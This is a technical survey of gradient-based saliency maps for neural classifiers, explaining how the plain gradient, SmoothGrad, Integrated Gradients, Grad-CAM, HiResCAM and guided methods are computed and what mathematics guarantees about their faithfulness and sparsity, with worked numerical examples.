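# Testing the faithfulness and sparsity of gradient-based saliency maps for neural classifiers

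## How gradient-based saliency maps are made, and what faithful and sparse mean

A saliency map gives each element of a classifier's input a score for how much it matters to a chosen output of the model. In a photograph the elements are pixels, and the map usually appears as a heatmap over the picture. Gradient-based maps take their scores from derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as an element changes. People use the maps to find out what a network relied on in a particular decision, such as whether a model that grades eye disease responded to lesions in the retina or to something else in the scan. The maps take little computation and nearly always look meaningful. It is harder to establish whether they describe the model correctly, partly because "correctly" can mean several things.

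### The plain gradient

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and computes a raw score, the logit $S_c(x)$, for each class $c$. The softmax function or, with a single class, the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ then converts logits into probabilities. The gradient of $S_c$ with respect to the input is the list of derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, one per input element. Training uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights, but a saliency map uses this input gradient, with the weights held fixed. One pass of backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers, computes all $d$ derivatives.

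Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these numbers into a saliency map by analogy with a linear model. If the score were $w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the slope of that function is the gradient. So the score of element $i$ is

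$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. They used logits rather than probabilities because the probability of one class can rise merely from a fall in the scores of the others.

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input, which can differ from how much each input contributed to the output. Let $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$ be a model with three inputs and no hidden layers, with $w = (1, 1, 3)$ and $x = (2, 1, 0)$. The logit is 3 and the output is 0.953. The slope of the sigmoid at 3 is about 0.045, so the gradient is $(0.045, 0.045, 0.136)$ and the third element ranks first. Adding 0.1 to $x_3$ does raise the output more than adding 0.1 to $x_1$, by 0.012 compared with 0.004. But $x_3$ is zero, so the map gives the highest rank to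 an element that adds nothing to the logit, which consists of 2 from the first element and 1 from the second.

### SmoothGrad

On real images the plain gradient has a more visible defect, which is that it looks noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives themselves fluctuate at very small scales. They moved an image along a segment so short that a person could not tell its ends apart. The network classified every image on the segment correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal along the way. Their remedy is a local average:

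$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2).$$

In practice, one adds independent Gaussian noise to each of $n$ copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. The user chooses the noise level $s$ and the number of samples $n$. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values worked well on an ImageNet classifier, and that maps changed little beyond 50 samples. The best noise level varied from image to image.

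SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity. In the three-input model, the gradient at every noisy copy of $x$ is a multiple of $w$, so the average gradient keeps the ratio 1:1:3 and the third element still ranks highest.

### From sensitivity to contribution

Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input gives $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, known as gradient times input. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. For the three-input model it gives $(0.090, 0.045, 0)$, so the third input drops from first place to last.

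The estimate is poor, though. The three scores add up to 0.136, whereas setting the whole input to zero lowers the output by 0.453, from 0.953 to 0.5. The sigmoid is nearly flat at a logit of 3 and gets much steeper as the logit falls to 0, but the gradient measures only the slope at 3. In the worst case, the function is completely flat at the input and the score is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU, the most common nonlinearity in image networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, although increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

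Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects derivatives along the whole way from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for absence, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

A computer replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Choose a baseline, such as a black image.
2. Place $m$ evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to the input.
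3. Compute the gradient at each point and average the results.
4. Multiply each averaged derivative by $x_i - x'_i$.

In the flat example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the entire change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the user can check the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of this total, and they advise adding steps when the sum is further off. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which is more strongly nonlinear.

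With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients for the three-input model is $(0.302, 0.151, 0)$, which sums to 0.453. This requires no numerical integration, because Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, proved an exact formula for any model that is a function of one weighted sum. For such a model, Integrated Gradients divides the change in output in proportion to $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, here 2:1:0. Approximating the integral with a 20-step sum gives a total of 0.437, about 3 percent too low.

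| Map of the same prediction | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_3 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.136 |
| Gradient times input | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 0.302 | 0.151 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 1, 1) | 0.020 | 0 | −0.061 |

All of these rows are correct. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, the effect of a tiny change, while Integrated Gradients measures contribution, a share of the difference between two outputs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls these local and global attribution. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while contribution is in units of output. If an input is recorded in grams instead of kilograms, its derivative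 shrinks a thousandfold but its gradient times input stays the same. The 2022 paper gives the example of $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ at the point $(0, 0)$. The derivative with respect to $X_1$ is 1 and with respect to $X_2$ is 0, yet the whole output of 1 comes from the cosine. Much of the apparent disagreement between saliency maps comes from this difference between sensitivity and contribution.

### The choice of baseline

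The last row of the table uses the same model, input and method as the row above it, but the baseline is now $(1, 1, 1)$. The model's output there is 0.993, which is 0.041 higher than at $x$, and the map divides this decrease from baseline to input among the elements. The third element has a negative score, the largest in absolute value, because being 0 instead of 1 lowers the output most. The second element scores zero because it equals its baseline value.

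Choosing a baseline therefore requires deciding what "missing" means, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines the assumptions behind several such choices. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the network's score is close to zero. A low score alone is not enough, because an adversary can imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and a map computed from that baseline would contain traces of the alteration. For object recognition they suggest a black image, though they acknowledge that an image of pure noise also shows no objects. For text they replace each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with a vector of zeros.

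Any pixel equal to its baseline value scores exactly zero, however the network uses it. Smilkov and colleagues raise this objection to gradient times input, using the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, the map can never highlight the ball, even when the classifier recognises it perfectly. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has the same problem.

### Grad-CAM and the guided methods

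Grad-CAM takes derivatives with respect to the last convolutional layer instead of the input. A convolutional network, the standard type for images in the 2010s, passes the picture through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations that shows where in the picture the filter responded. Late channels tend to respond to parts of objects and still roughly preserve their location. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines the channels of the last convolutional layer into a single map. Let $A^k$ be channel $k$ and $Z$ the number of cells in its grid.

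1. Compute the derivative of the logit $S_c$ with respect to every cell of every channel.
2. Average the derivatives over each channel to get its weight, $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial S_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$.
3. Add up the channels with these weights, and set negative totals to zero: $L = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring cells.

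The ReLU in step 3 keeps only regions that count as evidence for the class. Selvaraju and colleagues reason that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture, and they found that maps located objects less well without this step. For the networks VGG and AlexNet, the map has 14 by 14 cells, or 196 values. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, so the smoothness of the blobs in a published Grad-CAM picture comes from the interpolation.

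Guided Backpropagation, by contrast, produces strikingly sharp maps. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changed the rule for passing derivatives backwards through a ReLU. Let $a$ be the value that entered the unit and $G$ the derivative that arrives from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes $G$ on if $a$ is positive and passes zero otherwise. Guided Backpropagation passes $G$ on only if $a$ and $G$ are both positive. For example, an active unit that receives −2 from above would normally pass on −2, but under the guided rule it passes on 0, which removes any evidence that the unit was lowering the score. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is no longer a true gradient, so its values need not correspond to any change in the output.

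Guided Backpropagation also produces nearly the same map whichever class is chosen. In a photograph of a cat and a dog shown by Selvaraju and colleagues, its maps for the two animals are almost identical. Grad-CAM separates the animals but is too coarse to show why the network predicted "tiger cat" rather than some other cat. Their Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it element by element with the Guided Backpropagation map, which keeps fine detail such as stripes only in the region that Grad-CAM marks.

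### From a map to a mask

A saliency map ranks or scores input elements. To alter the input, many tests turn the map into a mask, an array of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies the input element by element. A binary mask contains only zeros and ones, while a soft mask can also contain values in between. The mask mean, which is the average value of a mask, is the fraction of the input that the mask lets through.

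Turning the raw scores into a picture or mask requires several choices that the model does not determine. The first is whether to take absolute values or keep only the positive scores. Smilkov and colleagues found positive gradients informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet. There, a dark ball on a bright background produces a negative gradient, and a white ball on a dark background produces a positive one. The second choice is how to scale the values. A few pixels often have gradients far above the rest, and dividing by the maximum would then leave the map almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. The last choice, needed only for a binary mask, is the threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues cut at 15 percent of the maximum to draw boxes around objects. Simonyan and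 colleagues treated the top 5 percent of pixels as certain foreground and the bottom 30 percent as background. They used an image-segmentation algorithm to assign the rest by colour, since a saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object.

For the three-input model, dividing each map by its largest value gives the soft masks $(0.33, 0.33, 1)$ for the gradient and $(1, 0.5, 0)$ for Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. The mask means are close, at 0.56 and 0.50. Multiplying the input by the gradient's mask reduces the model's output from 0.953 to 0.731, while the Integrated Gradients mask reduces it only to 0.924. The gradient's mask puts most of its weight on the third input, which is already zero. Multiplying by a mask moves inputs towards zero, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline accounts for the distance from zero. The test therefore shares an assumption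 with Integrated Gradients, so this result doesn't show that the gradient is wrong about the model.

For sound, the mask usually applies to a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy as the value. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and uses a Fourier transform to compute the energy at each frequency in each window. Many classifiers take in a mel spectrogram, which merges frequencies into bands to make the picture more compact. The merging discards information, so nobody can convert a masked mel spectrogram directly back into sound. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) avoids this problem by masking the original, linear spectrogram $X$. The masked-in part is $M \odot X$, where $\odot$ is cell-by-cell multiplication, and the masked-out part is $(1 - M) \odot X$. Either part can go through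 the usual preprocessing into the classifier or, with the timing information (the phase) of the original recording, back into a waveform that a person can listen to. Masking the linear spectrogram also means that setting a cell to zero silences it. On the logarithmic scale that many classifiers use, zero is an ordinary loudness and silence is a large negative number.

### Faithful, plausible, sparse

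A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a person expects to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, say that researchers often conflate the two. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because if they already knew how the model works, they would not need one. Human annotations are no better as a standard. For example, a box drawn around the dog in a photograph marks where the dog is, but the network may have used the lead or the grass.

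Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, but it reached only 82 percent accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network had learned a gender stereotype from the training pictures, in which 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. A map that highlighted the stethoscope would have looked more sensible but concealed this bias. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy rose to 90 percent.

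Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an opposite extreme, an explanation system for text that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the more plausible highlights accompany the right answers, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answers. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when a judge relies on it, as with a model that predicts reoffending.

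The SmoothGrad experiments are a milder example. Smilkov and colleagues compared methods on about 200 images by whether the highlights fell on the object and stayed off the background, which tests plausibility. They acknowledged this, and also that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map may be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing them away would make the map look better but be less accurate.

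Sparsity is the degree to which a map's total score is concentrated on a few input elements. Chalasani and colleagues measure it with the Gini index, which is 0 when all scores are equal and nearly 1 when one element has the entire score. They want sparse maps because a customer who is refused a loan, or a regulator who looks into the refusal, needs a short list of reasons. But a map can be sparse for reasons that have little to do with the model. In the three-input example, Integrated Gradients gives $x_3$ a score of zero because that input happened to be zero, even though it has the model's largest weight. Chalasani and colleagues similarly observe that maps of ordinary networks already count as sparse on images of handwritten digits, which are mostly black. Even a map that puts its entire score on one randomly chosen pixel is as sparse as a map can be. Paissan and colleagues therefore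 report sparsity separately from faithfulness.

Faithfulness is less settled than the definition suggests. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the term only partly specifies a relation between an explanation and a model. Anyone measuring it must still decide what the explanation claims, which changes to the input bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Disagreement can arise even when a model simply outputs the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1. Keeping only the first input leaves the output at 1, so that input is enough. Removing only the first input also leaves the output at 1, so by that test the first input does not matter.

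A map with one number per pixel cannot show that either of two inputs would have been enough on its own. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire model, which nobody could read. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because every explanation is an approximation, it will always fail to match the model on some input, so counterexamples alone prove little. They call for measuring how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

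## What mathematics guarantees about each method

Some properties of a saliency map follow from its formula alone, so they hold for every network that meets the formula's conditions. The best known is completeness, which means that the scores in an Integrated Gradients map add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

### Completeness

The proof is short. Let $\varphi(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line from baseline to input. By the chain rule,

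$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and $\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$ as the $i$-th term on the right.

The derivation needs a gradient along the line, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that networks with ReLU or max functions may lack one. For example, the model $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient anywhere on the line from baseline $(0, 0)$ to input $(1, 1)$, because the two inputs are equal there. Software usually sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. With that convention, writing the model as $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ gives the map $(1, 0)$, while writing the same function as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ gives $(0, 1)$. Both maps have the correct total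 of 1.

Even without a crease, a correct total doesn't determine how much each input gets, because the same proof works for any smooth path from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. On the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so it gets the entire change of 1. If we raise $x_1$ first and $x_2$ afterwards, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to grow, so $x_2$ gets the entire change. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each input 0.5. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing shared costs, which the popular method SHAP applies to model inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers seems "somewhat subjective". Even a map that divides the total equally among all pixels, including pixels the network never uses, would satisfy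 completeness.

Further requirements exclude that map. An input that doesn't affect the function's output must score zero, the map of a weighted sum of two models must be the weighted sum of their maps (linearity), and two networks that compute the same function must get the same map. Only path methods and their weighted averages satisfy these requirements and completeness, according to the version of the theorem in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). The straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values, though the Shapley average does so too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every proof that singles out Integrated Gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

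Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think such requirements are too restrictive. They proved that any complete, linear method that gives zero to input elements the model ignores equals the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero for a linear model, and they argue that known faults of gradient times input may therefore carry over to every such method. For image networks, the proof still allows large departures from gradient times input, because its bound on the remainder grows with the model's curvature and with the number of input elements, which is 150,528 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

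A defender of Integrated Gradients can argue that its map compares the input with a baseline, which the user has to choose sensibly. An experiment in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) supports this. It used two networks that give the same outputs for handwritten digits, but one takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other takes the same values shifted to between −1 and 0. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients produced different maps for the two networks. Zero is black for the first network and white for the second, so the maps compared the digit with different images. The maps agreed when the baseline was a black image for both networks.

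### Why a complete map can fail on questions about small changes

Users often want to know how a small change to an input would affect a model's output, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, cannot in general answer such questions better than guessing.

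Completeness can force the same score on two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. For example, take two models with one input each. Let model A be $f(x) = x$, and let model B equal $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - x$ from there on. Both output 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But raising the input to 1.1 raises A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9.

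The general proof has the same structure. For any two behaviours near $x$ that the user wants to tell apart, each function can be altered somewhere between the neighbourhood of $x$ and the baseline so that both receive the same score. For any rule that uses the score to decide between the two behaviours, the worst-case rates of correct answers under each behaviour therefore add up to at most 1, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

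The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns. A black image nearly always does.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions. ReLU networks of moderate size are, but linear models are not, and for a linear model these methods recover the behaviour exactly.

The plain gradient passes the test that the complete methods fail. At $x = 1$, it is 1 for model A and −1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient always correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in the input.

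Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, because a worst case over all possible networks may have little to do with the networks that training produces. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They then shifted features by up to 10 percent of their range to test how well each method predicted whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method performed at about chance. The image result is less relevant to how people use saliency maps, because the tests covered single pixels, ten per image, and people look at regions.

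The best defence of Integrated Gradients is that its scores are correct for a narrower question. The score of 1 for model B correctly accounts for the change from 0 to 1, and it is misleading only when used to predict the effect of going to 1.1. To predict that effect, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to test whether a watermark of ten pixels matters, detecting an effect more than 90 percent of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change faster than a known rate. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

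When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate networks may rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that, in this case, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of features all at once. Averaging the scores over many models gives a stable result but leaves such features tied.

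### SmoothGrad describes a blurred function

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Define a new function that averages the outputs instead:

$$f_s(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

This is $f$ after a Gaussian blur. The noise does not depend on $x$, so one can differentiate inside the average:

$$\nabla f_s(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big].$$

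The right side is SmoothGrad with unlimited samples, so it is the plain gradient of $f_s$, as *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states. It therefore describes the smoothed function $f_s$ instead of the model itself. For example, let $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, with $x = -0.1$ and $s = 0.2$. The model's output and gradient are both 0. About 31 percent of the noisy copies of $x$ are above zero, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.31. That is the correct slope of $f_s$, whose output at this point is 0.04.

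The identity holds only if the derivatives keep their signs until they are averaged. If a derivative is +1 on half of the copies and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, but the average of its absolute values is 1. Taking absolute values first measures how steep the function is around $x$, which is not the gradient of $f_s$.

The same map can also be written as $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x + \varepsilon)]/s^2$, which uses the model's outputs but not its derivatives. *GLIME* (2023) derives this formula by fitting a linear function to the outputs at the noisy copies. As $s$ shrinks to zero, the fit becomes more local and the map approaches the plain gradient.

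Blurring guarantees stability. If the output never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, then, by a theorem of Wang and colleagues, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the SmoothGrad map by at most $2Fr/s^2$. For a probability ($F = 1$) and $s = 0.15$, a step of length 0.01 can change the map by at most 0.89. In contrast, the gradient of a ReLU network can jump at a crease, however small the step. A stable map need not be faithful, since a map that stayed the same for every input would also be stable.

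Whether the substitution matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how the network responds to pictures that look like this one may well prefer $f_s$. Smilkov and colleagues defend SmoothGrad this way, suspecting that the fine fluctuations in the gradient are mostly meaningless. But if the network responds to sharp, pixel-sized changes, SmoothGrad hides that. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference between the smoothed and raw maps, which it calls the explanation gap. A SmoothGrad map should at least come with its value of $s$, because each value gives the gradient of a different function.

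### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM also averages gradients, but over positions in the picture, which can move the highlight to the wrong place. For example, a network's last convolutional layer might have one channel with three cells, followed by a single fully connected layer that multiplies each cell by its own weight and adds the results. The derivative of the logit with respect to each cell is then that cell's weight.

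| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Derivative of the logit | −1 | 7 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average derivative × activation) | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| HiResCAM (own derivative × activation) | −4 | 14 | 0 |

The class logit is $-4 + 14 + 0 = 10$. Only the middle cell raises it. The left cell lowers it, and the right cell has no effect. Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by the average derivative, 2, so it ranks the left cell first, the right cell second and the middle cell last.

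Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, discovered this flaw and removed the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds up the channels:

$$L = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k.$$

If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the logit is the sum of these products plus a constant. The map then shows exactly which cells raised the logit. It is less exact about pixels, because each cell responds to a wider area of the image than the block of pixels it covers.

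On photographs of everyday objects, Draelos and Carin found that Grad-CAM maps differed from HiResCAM maps for every class, in two networks of the required type. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes made it look as if a network had predicted a lung abnormality from the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Yet crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps judged the Grad-CAM highlights more focused on the named object for most classes, even though the Grad-CAM maps were less faithful to these networks.

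Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients does no harm in many common networks. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets average each channel over all positions before the final layer, so every cell in a channel has the same derivative. Averaging those derivatives changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps after scaling. For networks with several fully connected layers at the end, such as VGG, neither method is guaranteed to be faithful.

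### Adding the same function to every logit

For classifiers that end in a softmax, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, question our assumption so far that the logit is the right quantity to explain. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class's logit $S_c$ multiplies each $e^{S_c}$ by $e^{g(x)}$. This factor cancels when the softmax divides by the sum of these terms, so every probability stays the same. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything.

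Suppose the logit for "cat" is $2x_1$ and the logit for "dog" is 0. Adding $10x_2$ to both changes the gradient of the cat logit from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 10)$. Now $x_2$ dominates the map, although it never affects the probabilities. Grad-CAM has the same weakness when it is computed from logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered network whose predictions are identical to the original's but whose Grad-CAM map is radically different.

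Nobody deliberately adds such a function to an ordinary network, but training doesn't determine it either. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that nothing in training pushes a softmax classifier to relate shifts shared by all its logits systematically to the image. It is therefore puzzling that logit gradients show recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also define a rough model of what images of each class look like, with density proportional to $e^{S_c(x)}$, and that the gradient reflects this model. When they trained networks to bring that density closer to the real data, the gradients became more structured and informative. Training networks to move it further away made the gradients less so.

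The obvious remedy is to explain probabilities. For the logarithm of a probability,

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla S_k.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to each logit's gradient but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The gradient of a class's log-probability also stays the same, because it changes by $\nabla g - \sum_k p_k \nabla g$, which is zero since the probabilities sum to 1. The gradient of the difference between two logits, which is used to explain why the network preferred one class to another, is unchanged too. In a classifier with a single logit and a sigmoid, the probability determines the logit, so the logit can't change without changing the probability.

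A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, which is why Simonyan and colleagues avoided using probabilities. Probabilities also do not always give better maps. In tests with planted triggers, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities and integration methods did better with logits. A logit map is still accurate about the logit, but it is a mistake to treat it as an explanation of the prediction.

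### Rules that replace the gradient

Guided Backpropagation and its relatives change the backward pass itself, and here the mathematics is least favourable. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a network with one convolutional layer, one fully connected layer and random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a faithful map of it should look like noise. The plain gradient does. Guided Backpropagation instead reproduces the input image:

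1. At each patch of the picture, only filters that respond positively to the patch are active.
2. The guided rule keeps only those active filters whose weight towards the chosen class is positive.
3. The map adds up the remaining filters, now all with positive weights. They point in random directions, but all on the patch's side, so their sideways parts cancel and their sum points towards the patch itself.

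Choosing another class selects another random subset of filters with nearly the same sum. The plain gradient also includes filters with negative weights, so it has no such bias towards the patch. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, about a thousand are enough to recover the patch with an error below 0.1.

The argument is looser for trained weights, which are not random. Nie and colleagues reason that the trained filters of VGG-16 block some patches, such as those without edges, so the map recovers only part of the image. They also observed that the neurons in its first fully connected layer have similar weight distributions, which would explain why the map still hardly depends on the class. Their experiments are consistent with this. When an imperceptible change to an image of a panda made the network label it a "busby", a tall fur hat, the plain gradient map changed greatly,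 while the guided map barely changed.

Some methods, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass a score down from layer to layer in proportion to each unit's positive contribution. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries, and repeating this can make the maps for different classes almost the same. Suppose that every layer has two units and passes 60 percent of each unit's score to the unit directly below and 40 percent to the other unit. A score that starts entirely on the first unit, for "cat", becomes $(0.6, 0.4)$ after one layer, $(0.52, 0.48)$ after two and $(0.501, 0.499)$ after four. A score that starts entirely on the second unit, for "dog", becomes $(0.499, 0.501)$ after four layers.

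Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that long products of such matrices converge in this way under mild conditions. In the limit, the upper layers can change only the overall scale of the map, even though the last layer decides the class. Real networks have finitely many layers, so they also measured the effect by inserting random scores at the top of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For nearly all the modified rules, the maps had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Weight randomization separated the methods into the same two groups.

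The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM avoid this convergence because they do not modify the rules of backpropagation. Among the methods that do modify them, DeepLIFT, which passes down differences from a reference input, also avoids it because it lets positive and negative scores mix. When Sixt and colleagues prevented the mixing, DeepLIFT converged too. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT can also give different maps to two networks that compute the same function, because the chain rule does not hold for finite differences.

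Defenders of the modified rules don't have to claim that the maps contain scores. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the maps as pictures of the input information that the network uses, and proposes feeding a map back into the model to check whether that information is enough for the decision. Sixt and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the maps may be adequate when local, low-level features determine the class and the image contains no evidence for another class, as with signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

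## Why some saliency maps are very sparse

One saliency map of a prediction may be a scatter of bright dots, while another map of the same prediction is a broad glow over half the picture. The method, the network and the input can all contribute to this difference. Separating these causes requires a measure of how concentrated a map is, and researchers use several measures that don't always give consistent results.

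### How to measure concentration

The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures how unequally people share wealth. For a saliency map, take the absolute values of the $d$ scores and sort them from the smallest, $v_{(1)}$, to the largest, $v_{(d)}$. Then

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\sum_j v_j}\cdot\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}.$$

The smallest scores get the largest weights, so $G$ is low when small scores make up a good share of the total. If $k$ elements share the total equally and the rest score zero, $G = 1 - k/d$. A map with its entire score on one element therefore has $G = 1 - 1/d$, slightly below 1.

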